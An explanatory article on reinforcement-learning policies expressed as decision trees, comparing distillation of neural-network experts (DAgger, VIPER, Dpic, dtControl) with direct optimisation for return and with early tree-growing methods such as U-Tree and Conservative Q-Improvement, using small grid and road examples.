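# Decision-tree policies in reinforcement learning: learning them directly or copying them from neural networks

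## What is a decision-tree policy, and what are the two ways to get one?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action, which leads to a numerical reward and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Today the policy is usually a neural network with thousands of weights, and a person can't read the reason for any particular action from them.

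A decision-tree policy is a rule for acting that consists of threshold tests. Each test compares something the agent observes with a fixed number ("is the speed below 0.3?"), and the answer leads to another test or to an action. If the tree is small, a person can work through it by hand and a program can check every branch.

There are two ways to get a decision-tree policy. Distillation fits a tree to the behaviour of a good existing policy, usually a trained neural network. Direct learning chooses a tree by the reward the tree itself earns. Distillation is the more common route. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and found 17 that distil a policy into a tree and 10 that learn a tree directly, though a few of those 10 used trees only to estimate values and did not aim for readability. Which route gives the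 better tree depends on what each one optimises.

### The task: states, actions, returns

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that affects what comes next.

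A robot moves on a floor of twelve tiles. The column x runs from 0 to 3, left to right, and the row y from 0 to 2, bottom to top. The robot starts at (0,0), its charging dock is at (3,2), and there is an open stairwell at (2,0). It can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Reaching the dock gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. The episode ends when the robot reaches the dock or falls down the stairwell. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Each move here has only one possible outcome, but the definition needs probabilities for tasks like FrozenLake, a common test task in which the agent crosses a frozen lake full of holes. There, an attempt to go up moves the agent up, left or right with equal probability.

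The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, and a good policy has a high expected return. The robot needs at least five moves to reach the dock, so its best return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action there and following a given policy afterwards. Suppose the robot is at (1,0) and moves optimally after its current move. Going up then has a Q-value of 0.9³ = 0.729, and going right has a Q-value of 0 because the stairwell is there. At the starting tile, up and right both have a Q-value of about 0.656, so the two moves are equally good.

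Raw returns mean little across tasks, so researchers rescale them:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{J - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{best}} - J_{\text{random}}}$$

where $J$ is the expected return of the policy in question. A random policy scores 0 and the best unrestricted policy scores 1. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, use this scale and point out that a small tree can land below 0. The robot shows how: random moves earn about 0.06 from the start, so a policy that always walks into the stairwell has a normalised return of about −0.1. The scale isn't universal. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, put the expert that the small policy copies at 1, so a score of 1 there means "as good as the expert", which may be less than the best possible.

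### Reading a tree

Here is a tree policy for the robot:

- Is y ≤ 0.5? If yes, go up.
- If no, is x ≤ 2.5? If yes, go right. If no, go up.

Trace the tile (2,1) through it. The row is 1, so the answer to the first test is no. The column is 2, so the answer to the second is yes, and the robot goes right. Doing this for every tile gives the full policy:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
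| **y = 2** | right | right | right | dock |
| **y = 1** | right | right | right | up |
| **y = 0** | up | up | stairwell | up |

From the start the robot goes up, right, right, right, up, and docks in five moves. No policy does better.

The internal nodes hold the tests, and the leaves hold the actions. The topmost internal node is the root, and the depth is the largest number of tests between the root and any leaf. This tree has depth 2, two internal nodes and three leaves. A tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves and 2^d − 1 tests, so a tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves and seven tests. It can therefore choose among at most eight different actions, which is restrictive in a task like the stock-ordering problem of Vos and Verwer, which has 100 actions. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a tree formally using a function that assigns to each internal node a predicate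 comparing one variable with a constant, and uses T(s) to denote the leaf that state s reaches. Some methods store Q-values or action probabilities in the leaves and choose the action from those values.

Both tests in the robot's tree are axis-aligned, meaning each compares a single input with a threshold. An oblique test compares a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold. A single oblique test, which sends the robot up if 2x − 5y ≥ 0 and right otherwise, reproduces the table exactly with half the tests. But most readers can't interpret "2x − 5y" the way they can "is it in the bottom row?" Kohler and colleagues cite user studies in which people found ordinary trees easier to understand than models built on equations, including oblique trees.

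Most of this literature relies on simulatability, a notion from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton noted that this can mean two things for trees, because the whole tree can grow much faster than the path to any single leaf. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 tests, but each decision uses only ten of them, so a person can work out why the agent turned left just now but not everything it might ever do. Lipton concluded that trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. In more recent work on tree policies, *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (Hirota, Sane and Paleja, 2026) likewise holds that people can comprehend a tree only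 if it is sparse.

There is no principled limit on how deep a tree can be and still be interpretable. Vos and Verwer call the precise limit debatable and settle on depth 3. Kohler and colleagues measure both of Lipton's senses automatically. They translate every policy into plain step-by-step code, then use the time it takes to compute one decision to measure how hard a single decision is to follow, and the code's size in bytes to measure how hard the whole policy is to read. These measures stand in for human effort because user studies are expensive.

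### Growing a tree from labelled examples

The usual way to build a tree comes from supervised learning, where the learner has a fixed table of examples, each with its correct answer. The best-known algorithm is CART (classification and regression trees), which Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. It starts with all the examples in one group, tries every input and every threshold, and keeps the split that leaves the two new groups purest. A common measure is the Gini impurity, $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of the group with label k. It is 0 when the whole group has the same label.

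Suppose the examples are the ten tiles where the robot has to choose, each labelled with the action in the table above. Four are labelled "up" and six "right", so the impurity is 1 − (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.48. Splitting at y ≤ 0.5 lowers the weighted average impurity to 0.17, while the best split on the column, x ≤ 2.5, lowers it only to 0.30, so CART splits at y ≤ 0.5 first. The tiles in the bottom row then all have the same label, and splitting the remaining seven at x ≤ 2.5 separates their labels perfectly, which reproduces the robot's tree.

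This procedure is greedy, in that it picks the best split now and never goes back. That can go badly wrong. If the right action depends on whether exactly one of two switches is on, neither switch alone improves the purity, and CART sees nothing to gain from the first split of a depth-2 tree that would be perfect. Greedy fitting persists because the alternative is expensive. As Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, explains, finding the optimal tree is NP-hard, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with depth. (Exact solvers for small trees do exist.)

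Neural networks avoid this kind of search because they have gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the result. Policy-gradient methods, a large family in reinforcement learning, adjust the weights using the gradient of the expected return. A hard threshold has no useful gradient. Moving the robot's second threshold from 2.5 to 2.1 changes no tile's action, so the return stays at 0.656 and the slope is zero. Moving it further, to 1.9, makes the robot turn up one column early. It reaches the top row at (2,2), where the same leaf sends it up again, and it pushes against the wall forever, so the return drops to 0 in a single jump. The choice of which input to test is also discrete, so it has no gradient either.

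### Why control differs from classification

In supervised learning, misclassifying one patient doesn't change which patient comes next. Vos and Verwer say this is why existing solvers for optimal trees don't carry over to control. These solvers assume a fixed training set of independent samples, but in an MDP the action taken in one state affects which actions are best in others.

A policy can pick a best action on more tiles than another and still earn a lower return. Suppose we change one leaf of the robot's tree so that it goes right in the bottom row instead of up. The new tree still picks a best action on eight of the ten tiles, since going right from (0,0) is as good as going up. But the robot's next move takes it into the stairwell, so its return is 0. If we instead keep the original actions in the bottom two rows and make the robot go left everywhere in the top row, the policy picks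 a best action on only seven tiles. It still earns the full 0.656, because the robot is never in the top row before it docks.

The threshold of 1.9 fails because the tree goes up from (2,1) and then does the wrong thing on the next tile. Going up is not a mistake in itself, since the dock is two moves away either way and the Q-value is 0.9 with perfect play afterwards. How good an action is therefore depends on the rest of the tree, whereas an expert's estimate of its value assumes that the expert will make the following moves. This difference matters little when the tree is large enough to copy every move, but it can matter a great deal when the tree's size is limited.

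### What each route optimises, and what it needs

Distillation turns control back into classification. It gathers a set D of states, has the expert π_E label each one with an action, and looks for the tree T within the size limit that disagrees least:

$$\min_T \sum_{s \in D} w(s)\,\mathbf{1}[T(s) \neq \pi_E(s)]$$

In the plain version, the weights w(s) are all 1. VIPER, the best-known algorithm of this kind, computes them from the expert's Q-values, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the expected return. The reward affects the objective only through these weights. In practice, the search for T usually uses CART, with impurity as a proxy for the number of disagreements.

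Copying a network needs a trained expert and a supply of states, which may come from a simulator or from recordings of the expert. It doesn't need the transition probabilities, and it can reuse experts that others have trained, as Kohler and colleagues did by taking theirs from a public collection. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, similarly recorded state-action pairs from trained networks and fitted a standard tree classifier with up to 1,024 leaves. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the tree scored 488 and the network 500. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree scored 5,023 and the network 8,898, a gap that Ringer and Tokic suspect was caused by the cap on leaves. On one lunar-landing task the tree outscored the network, 233 to 149, perhaps because the network had overfitted.

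The CartPole tree grew far larger than the task required. Ringer and Tokic then removed branches one batch at a time, re-running the policy to check that the reward had not dropped, and got down to six leaves with no loss of performance. I read this as a small demonstration that matching the network and maximizing reward are different objectives, since most of the original tree served only to match the network.

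Direct learning keeps the original objective and restricts only the kind of policy:

$$\max_T \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; \text{actions chosen by } T\right]$$

A direct method needs no expert, but it does need a way to measure a tree's return. The 2023 method of Vos and Verwer needs the complete MDP, with every transition probability and reward, and passes it to a solver as a single optimisation problem. On the 16-tile version of FrozenLake, it found a depth-2 tree with a discounted return of 0.37 (at γ = 0.99) and proved that no other depth-2 tree does better. VIPER can't prove this even when it finds the best tree. For other direct methods, a simulator is enough. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) adjusts the complete tree with policy gradients estimated from simulated episodes. The search is harder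 without an expert. Vos and Verwer (2023) estimate that there are about 10¹⁰ possible depth-3 trees for the 16-tile lake and about 10¹⁴ for a lake of 144 tiles.

The two routes differ in their objective, though they can share tools. The 2024 method of Vos and Verwer uses the standard heuristics for growing regression trees, but it is direct because it chooses which tree to keep by its return. Direct methods can also use neural networks. Iterative Bounding MDPs, which Topin and colleagues introduced in 2021, add actions that test the state, so that a suitable policy in the enlarged task is equivalent to a decision tree for the original one. A neural network can learn in the enlarged task, and the user then keeps only the tree. Differentiable decision trees, from Silva and colleagues, soften the thresholds so that the tree can be trained on reward with gradients, then harden them at the end.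 The hardened tree only approximates the soft one and may perform worse, so this kind of direct method can lose return in its last step even though it copies no expert.

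## How does distillation work, and when does the copy fall short?

The result of distillation depends heavily on which states the expert labels. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, is to run the expert, record each state it visits and the action it takes there, and fit a tree to these pairs.

Its weakness is that the tree may end up in states the expert never visited. On the robot's twelve tiles, for example, the expert goes up once, right three times and up again. A tree that wrongly goes up from (1,1) arrives at (1,2), a tile that is not in the recording. Its action there depends on where the thresholds happened to fall, so one mistake easily leads to another.

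Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the worst case. If each step costs between 0 and 1, an episode lasts T steps, and the tree disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, the tree's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. The tree has T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability ε, and after that mistake it may incur the maximum cost on every remaining step. With 100 steps and one mistake per 1,000 decisions, the bound is 10 extra units of cost out of a possible 100. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the extra cost would be at most 0.1. The bound is tight, meaning that in some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of the episode length.

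### DAgger: label the states the tree reaches

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). In the first round, the expert acts and the algorithm fits a policy (here, a tree) to the recording. In each later round, the current tree chooses the actions, and the expert labels every state the tree reaches with the action it would have taken there. The algorithm adds these examples to all the earlier ones and fits the next tree to the combined set. At the end, it keeps the tree that does best in validation. DAgger therefore needs an expert that can label any state on request, such as a trained network, rather than a log of old recordings.

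DAgger's guarantee replaces T²ε with uTε. ε is the smallest error that any policy of the permitted kind makes on the collected data, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action forfeits the rest of the episode, u is about as large as T and the guarantee is no better than behaviour cloning's.

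DAgger also counts every disagreement with the expert equally. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a car near the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the expert keeps going straight, which is very easy to imitate, so a learner can reach high agreement by driving off the cliff at once.

### VIPER: weight the states by what is at stake

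VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, keeps DAgger's loop and adds the expert's Q-values. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the latest tree for M episodes and record every state. In the first round, run the expert.
2. Label each state with the expert's action and add it to the data from all earlier rounds.
3. Give each state the weight $w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, where V(s) is the value of following the expert from s. Draw a new training set from the collection, choosing states with probability proportional to their weight.
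4. Fit a tree to this training set with CART.

After N rounds, VIPER returns the tree that did best in cross-validation.

The weight is the difference between the Q-values of the expert's action and the worst available action. At tile (1,0), next to the robot's stairwell, going up has a Q-value of 0.729 and going right has a Q-value of 0, so the weight is 0.729. At the starting tile, the worst action is to bump into a wall and lose one step, which lowers the value from 0.656 to 0.590, so the weight is only 0.066. Relative to how often each tile was visited, tile (1,0) therefore appears about eleven times as often in the training set as the starting tile. The weighting changes only the training set, so CART needs no changes.

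Many experts come from policy-gradient training and have no Q-values, so in these cases Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action. The weight then measures how strongly the network favours its most probable action over its least probable, which may not reflect how much reward depends on the choice.

The weighting makes trees much smaller. On a version of the Atari game Pong in which the agent observes seven numbers, such as the positions of the ball and paddle, VIPER ran for 80 rounds of 10 episodes each and produced a 769-node tree that earned the maximum score of 21. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. Bastani and colleagues think this is likely because VIPER prioritizes accuracy on critical states. But even 127 nodes is far more than anyone can simulate by hand.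 On HalfCheetah, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theory behind VIPER concerns Q-DAgger, a version of the algorithm that minimises a convex loss, which means a loss whose every local minimum is also a global one. With high probability, and after enough rounds, at least one of its policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi_E) - T\varepsilon_N - \tilde{O}(1)$$

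where J is the return, π_E is the expert, and the last term grows at most logarithmically. The quantity ε_N is the smallest average weighted loss that any permitted policy achieves on the states from all N rounds.

The inequality compares the result with the expert, and it is useful only if some permitted tree can copy the expert well in the states that matter. When the expert is complicated and trees are limited to depth 3, ε_N may be so large that the inequality rules nothing out. The inequality also doesn't compare the result with the best tree of the same size, which is the comparison someone who has fixed the size in advance needs. The theorem doesn't cover trees in any case, because their loss isn't convex, and Bastani and colleagues call the CART step a heuristic.

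### Exact copies

If the tree can grow without limit, ε_N is not a concern. The tool *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) builds trees from controllers that other software has already proved correct. It recursively splits the controller's table of states and actions until all the states in each leaf have the same actions. As *dtControl 2.0* (2021) explains, the resulting tree reproduces the table and doesn't generalise as trees in machine learning usually do.

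Exact copying still leaves some freedom, because a controller may permit several actions in one state. In one cruise-control example, the car may decelerate, stay in neutral or accelerate in some situations. While building the tree, dtControl can pick one of the permitted actions so that neighbouring states share an action. The resulting tree uses a safe subset of the actions the original controller permits. With this technique, Ashok and colleagues got trees with fewer than ten decision nodes on five of their ten case studies.

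Those small trees depend on the freedom to choose. When Vos and Verwer gave dtControl the optimal policy for a robot in a 5×5×5 grid, the exact copy had 68 decision nodes, but a tree with 7 decision nodes, optimised for reward, performed equally well. The rest of the comparison therefore depends on size limits and the imitation gap, which is the return lost when a small tree copies an expert instead of being optimised for reward.

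### Ten positions, one test

A small example shows where the gap comes from. A road has ten positions and three lanes. At each position, the driver picks a lane, collects its reward and moves on. The reward is always 0.9 in lane 1 and 1 in lanes 2 and 3, with 5 subtracted if the driver hits a pothole. Lane 2 has potholes at the odd positions and lane 3 at the even ones. The expert avoids them all and gets a total undiscounted reward of 10. The tree may use only one test, which compares the position with a threshold, so it has two leaves.

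The expert alternates between lanes 3 and 2, starting in lane 3. The best copy takes lane 3 at position 1 and lane 2 from then on. It agrees with the expert at six of the ten positions, the most any one-test tree can, and earns 1 at each. At the other four it hits a pothole and earns −4 each time, so its return is 6 − 16 = −10.

The tree with the highest return takes lane 3 at position 1 and lane 1 at every later position. Its return is 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1, although it agrees with the expert at only one of the ten positions.

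VIPER doesn't fix this, because at every position the worst lane is worth 5 less than the best, so all ten weights are equal and the resampling changes nothing. The expert also never drives in lane 1, so that lane never appears as a label and CART can't put it in a leaf.

The fix is to penalise each action by its shortfall, V(s) − Q(s,a), instead of treating all wrong actions as equally bad. The penalty is then 0 for the clean lane, 0.1 for lane 1 and 5 for the lane with the pothole. The best copy has a total penalty of 4 × 5 = 20 and the lane-1 tree has 0.9, so a learner that minimises the total picks the lane-1 tree. For both trees, the return is exactly 10 minus the total penalty.

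Bastani and colleagues prove a related result about a corridor. The best exit, a door just before the left end, gives a reward of T, and the right end gives slightly less. An agent that always goes left agrees with the expert everywhere except at the door, which it walks past, so it earns nothing. An agent that always goes right disagrees with the expert almost everywhere but earns nearly the maximum. The first agent scores better on agreement, while the second scores better on per-action shortfall. However, the theorem doesn't cover the weights that VIPER uses. In this corridor an impossible move ends the episode, so the worst action forfeits T in every cell where the choice matters, and the weights are all equal there too.

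### Charging each action its own cost

Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, build the repair into the tree-growing step. Their starting point is an identity that relates the return of any policy T to that of the expert:

$$J(T) = J(\pi_E) + \sum_s \rho_T(s)\, A(s, T(s))$$

Here A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is the advantage, the negative of the shortfall, and ρ_T(s) is the occupancy, the discounted frequency of T's visits to s. The sum adds up what T loses relative to the expert at the states it visits.

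Their algorithm, Dpic, replaces disagreement with −A(s,a) as the cost of choosing action a in state s, and picks splits that separate states where different actions have low cost. Scoring splits by the drop in minimum cost doesn't always work. On the ten-position road, a split after position 5 leaves lane 1 with the lowest cost on both sides, so the minimum cost doesn't change. If every available split is like that, the choice between them is arbitrary. Li and colleagues therefore use the entropy of the costs, which still distinguishes such splits.

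Dpic learns from a fixed recording of the expert. Li and colleagues prefer this to VIPER's growing collection, where states that a poor early tree reaches but the expert never would can shape the final tree. The drawback is that the recording gives the expert's visits ρ_E, while the identity requires the tree's own visits ρ_T. On the ten-position road the two are the same because every driver passes each position once, which is why the repair worked perfectly.

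Elsewhere they differ, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the plain objective works only when the tree is large. For smaller trees they add a penalty α for each disagreement with the expert, to keep the tree near the recorded states. This penalty partly reverses the improvement. On the ten-position road, the total becomes 0.9 + 9α for the lane-1 tree and 20 + 4α for the best copy. When α is above 3.82, the copy that hits four potholes has the lower total again.

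### When the tree can't follow the expert

The Q-values assume that the expert acts from the next step on, and no reweighting changes that. Ross and Bagnell's AggreVaTe algorithm, for example, runs the learner up to a random moment, tries an action, hands control to the expert for the rest of the episode and records the total cost. That cost reflects how well the expert can do after the action, but a small tree may do far worse.

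Ross and Bagnell describe a case where two roads lead to a goal, a short, narrow one with a cliff on either side and a longer, safe one. The expert takes the narrow road. No policy in the permitted class can stay on it, but some could drive the safe road to the end. The expert's costs still make the narrow road look better at the fork, so the learner takes it and eventually falls off.

Adding a junction before position 1 of the ten-position road is enough to show the same thing in numbers. At the junction, lane 1 exits onto a side road, which gives a reward of 5 and ends the drive. Lanes 2 and 3 continue onto the old road and give no reward at the junction. On the old road, lane 1 is closed, and choosing it gives a reward of −4.

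The expert continues and earns 10, so its Q-values put the shortfall of leaving at 5 and that of continuing at 0. Among one-test trees, though, the best that continues earns −10, just as before, while a tree that exits earns 5. The exiting tree is clearly better. But now add up the shortfalls over the expert's eleven positions:

- The best tree that continues has a total of 20, from four potholes.
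- The best tree that exits has a total of 30. Leaving accounts for 5, and the other 25 comes from positions on the old road that it would never reach.

Fitting a tree to the expert's visits therefore selects the tree that continues. Adding the states this tree visits to the data doesn't help, because it also passes all eleven positions, so the totals keep the same ratio. Keeping the best tree from all the rounds doesn't help either, since none of them exits. If each tree's total counted only the states it visits itself, the totals would be 20 for the continuing tree and 5 for the exiting tree, and the exiting tree would be selected. But the states a tree visits depend on the tree, so computing those totals for every candidate means evaluating each one by its return, which is direct learning.

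### The 12×12 frozen lake

Vos and Verwer found this failure in a standard task. They drew a 12×12 map for FrozenLake, gave VIPER the exact optimal policy and its Q-values, and limited the tree to depth 3. The tree's normalised return averaged 0.19 over three repetitions, with a standard error of 0.09. A solver that optimised a depth-3 tree directly for return reached 0.68 within two hours. It hadn't proved this tree optimal, so the gap between VIPER's tree and the best depth-3 tree may be larger.

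They then ran both trees 10,000 times and mapped the paths. The optimal policy often passes through the right-hand part of the lake, and VIPER's tree uses some of its leaves to set actions there. But an agent following VIPER's tree almost never reaches that part. The tree has too few leaves left for the left-hand part, where the agent spends its time, and the agent falls into holes that the directly optimised tree avoids.

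More depth doesn't fix the problem quickly:

| Maximum depth | VIPER | Optimised for return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

VIPER's tree of depth 3 had up to four more leaves than its tree of depth 2, but it earned a lower return. The extra leaves presumably still improved the match with the expert somewhere.

Some of the gap could come from CART's greedy splitting, and the path analysis doesn't separate the two causes. Another of Vos and Verwer's tasks shows that CART alone can cause a large gap. In that task, the right action follows the two-switch pattern that misleads greedy splitting, and the next state is random, so the tree's actions don't affect which states it visits. A depth-2 tree can play perfectly, but VIPER scored only 0.34 at depth 3. A cleaner test on the frozen lake would be to fit an optimal classification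 tree to VIPER's weighted data and measure how much of the 0.49 remained. The paths suggest that much of it would, since the weighted data favor the leaves for the right-hand side. On three of the 13 tasks, VIPER matched the solver's perfect score at depth 3.

### When several experts are equally good

Even a perfect expert may be needlessly hard to copy. *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) focuses its main experiments on direct learning, but an appendix shows this problem in a four-cell grid where the goal is the bottom-right cell. Only actions taken in the goal earn a reward, and they all earn the same amount. An optimal tree needs only one test, going right if the agent is in the left column and down otherwise.

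An expert that goes left in the goal is just as good, because its action there makes no difference. But it uses three actions (right, down and left), and a tree with one test has only two leaves. If one leaf is "left", the agent can get stuck. For example, if the tree's action is right in the left column and left in the right column, the agent moves back and forth along the top row forever.

Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates Q-values from experience, found an optimal expert policy in all 100 training runs. When it broke ties between equally good actions by a fixed order, it most often produced the expert that goes left in the goal. DAgger and VIPER then found the optimal tree less often than when Q-learning broke ties at random. With random tie-breaking, VIPER almost always found the optimal tree.

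With exact Q-values, VIPER should not have this problem, because every action in the goal has the same value and the goal cell would get zero weight. The failures therefore probably come from small errors in the learned values, which give the cell some weight. Large tasks often contain states where several actions are about equally good, and a network's choice between them depends on chance in training. dtControl can use that freedom when a controller lists every permitted action, but not when a network outputs only one action for each state.

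## How did early reinforcement learning grow trees during training?

A tree that grows while the agent learns doesn't copy an expert, so it isn't affected by an expert's quirks. Early methods start with a single leaf that covers every state and replace leaves with tests as the agent gains experience. They differ mainly in their criteria for splitting a leaf.

### U-Tree: split where the returns differ

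U-Tree is the ancestor of most of these methods. McCallum, in *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* (1996), presents it as a way for an agent to work out which of its many inputs matter. It built on an earlier tree-growing method, the G-algorithm of Chapman and Kaelbling. The leaves serve as the agent's own simplified set of states, and each leaf holds a Q-value for every action. Training repeats four steps:

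1. Record the latest transition (observation, action, reward, next observation), pass it down the tree and store it in the leaf it reaches.
2. Update that leaf's Q-values. For each action, average the reward plus γ times the best Q-value in the next leaf, over all stored transitions that used the action.
3. Try out candidate splits below the leaf. McCallum calls these provisional branches the fringe. Divide the leaf's transitions among them and compare the future discounted rewards on each side with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.
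4. If the difference is statistically significant, turn the fringe nodes into real leaves, give them their share of the parent's transitions and grow a new fringe below them.

A test in U-Tree can also refer to the past, such as what the agent observed one step earlier, so the tree can serve as memory when the current observation doesn't reveal the whole state.

McCallum tested U-Tree on a simulated highway where the agent steers between slower and faster trucks. The agent can look in a direction or move into the lane it is looking at. The reward is −10 for scraping a slower truck, −1 for each step with a fast truck honking behind, and 0.1 for each step of clear progress. The agent has more than 2,500 possible sensor readings and sometimes has to remember three steps, so a fixed three-step memory would need about 16 billion states. U-Tree used 143 and outperformed a policy that an expert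 had spent two hours writing by hand. That is a very compact set of states, but a tree with 143 leaves is far too large to read as a policy.

U-Tree has a branch for each value of a feature, such as "near" or "far", so a continuous input has to be divided into ranges beforehand. Uther and Veloso (1998), in *Tree Based Discretization for Continuous State Space Reinforcement Learning*, removed this requirement with Continuous U Tree, which uses techniques from regression trees to find its own thresholds.

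### Why accurate values need large trees

U-Tree splits a leaf when the returns inside it differ, but returns can differ greatly between states where the agent should take the same action.

Suppose one leaf covers tiles (1,2) and (2,2) in the top row of the robot's floor. Going right is best on both, and the robot has done so ten times from each. From (2,2) it reaches the dock and earns 1. From (1,2) it earns nothing and lands on (2,2), which is in the same leaf. The leaf's Q-value for going right therefore satisfies Q = (0.9Q + 1)/2, which gives 0.909. The ten transitions from (1,2) each have an estimated return of 0.9 × 0.909 = 0.818, and the ten from (2,2) each have a return of 1. If the tile made no difference, the two sets of returns would separate this completely only about once in 92,000 tries, so the difference passes the test and U-Tree splits the leaf.

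After the split, one leaf has a Q-value of 0.9 and the other a Q-value of 1, and both values are now exactly correct. Both leaves still send the robot right, so it earns the same reward as before, but the tree has one more test to read.

A tree needs three leaves to represent the robot's policy on the whole floor, but ten, one per tile, to represent the optimal values exactly. Those values run from 0.656 at the start to 1 next to the dock. Tiles with equal values lie along diagonals, so any axis-aligned leaf that contains two of them also contains a tile with a different value.

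*Policy Tree* (Das Gupta, Talvitie and Bowling, 2015) makes the same point with a small grid world in which the agent senses only the walls around it. A single test for a wall above the agent is enough for an optimal policy. A value tree would have to tell all the cells apart, which would require past observations.

Pyeatt and Howe's method (2001) also builds its tree step by step and splits on Q-values. In Pyeatt's 2003 version, each leaf keeps a history of the changes to its Q-values and splits when this history appears to come from two distributions. In the top-row leaf, every transition from (2,2) raises the Q-value from 0.909 towards 1, and every transition from (1,2) lowers it towards 0.818. These changes form two groups, so this method also makes the unnecessary split.

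### Conservative Q-Improvement: split where the policy gains

Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019), in *Conservative Q-Improvement*, set out to grow trees that people can read, and changed the reason for splitting. Conservative Q-Improvement (CQI) adds a test only if it expects the test to raise the policy's return. Each leaf L keeps its Q-values as in ordinary Q-learning. For each candidate split, it also keeps the Q-values that the left and right children would have, and how often the agent would visit each child. The value of a split is

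$$\Delta Q = V_P\left[v_l\left(\max_{a'} Q_l(a') - Q_L(a)\right) + v_r\left(\max_{a'} Q_r(a') - Q_L(a)\right)\right]$$

where a is the action the agent has just taken, Q_l and Q_r are the children's Q-values, and v_l and v_r are the shares of the leaf's visits that go to each side. V_P is the product of the visit frequencies on the path from the root to the leaf, which works out as the share of all steps that the agent spends in that leaf. A large improvement in a rarely visited corner therefore counts for little.

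The top-row leaf has a best Q-value of 0.909. Its children's best Q-values are 0.818 and 1, and each child gets half the visits. These differ from the leaf's value by −0.091 and +0.091, which cancel, so the split has a value of 0. The differences cancel whenever the same action is best on both sides, because the leaf's Q-value for that action is the average of its children's.

Now suppose that moving right is worth 1 and moving up is worth 0.2 on one tile, and that these values are swapped on the other. The leaf averages each action's value to 0.6, while each child would have an action worth 1. If the agent spends all its time in this leaf, the split is worth 0.4.

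The cancellation is exact only when a is the leaf's best action. As written, the formula uses whatever action the agent has just taken, including random exploratory ones. If the robot has just tried an action worth 0.7 in the top-row leaf, the formula gives the useless split a value of about 0.21. This error could matter most when CQI chooses its first tests, because the agent explores on every step at the start of training.

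CQI compares the value of the best split with a threshold. If the value is higher, CQI makes the split and resets the threshold to its starting level. Otherwise, it multiplies the threshold by a number slightly below 1, so smaller gains become acceptable over time. The threshold starts high because leaf values are unreliable just after a split, and only a large gain justifies another. But the threshold keeps falling until the next split, so if training continues long enough without a useful one, noise in the estimates will eventually trigger an unhelpful split.

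Roth and colleagues tested CQI on RobotNav, a simulated task in which a robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They compared it with their own implementation of Pyeatt's method, tuned both by grid search, trained for 500,000 steps and averaged ten trials:

| Method | Average tree size | Average reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Pyeatt's method | 194.2 | −75.7 |
| CQI, tuned for reward | 20.2 | −18.6 |
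| CQI, tuned for size | 7 | −27.2 |

The sizes evidently include leaves, so a tree of size 7 has three tests and four leaves. Nine of the ten trials that produced these trees averaged −18.8, almost the same as the trees three times as large. The tenth failed and, judging from the averages, scored about −103. Pyeatt's method scored about the same when Roth and colleagues forced it to produce trees of about 20 nodes, which suggests that a robot scores roughly this when it hasn't learned the task.

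The threshold's starting level controls the size of the tree partly by determining how long the threshold takes to fall far enough for a split. The threshold shrank by 0.01% per step, and the smallest trees came from a starting level of 10⁷. From there it takes about 161,000 steps to fall to 1, so a training run has time for three splits of that value, which matches the number in the trees. When Roth and colleagues varied only the starting level, the trees shrank steadily as it rose. Above 10⁸ the reward dropped below −100 because the tree no longer had time to make the splits it needed. Users can't request the best tree with three tests directly from CQI, so they have to find a starting level that produces trees of about that size for a given length of training.

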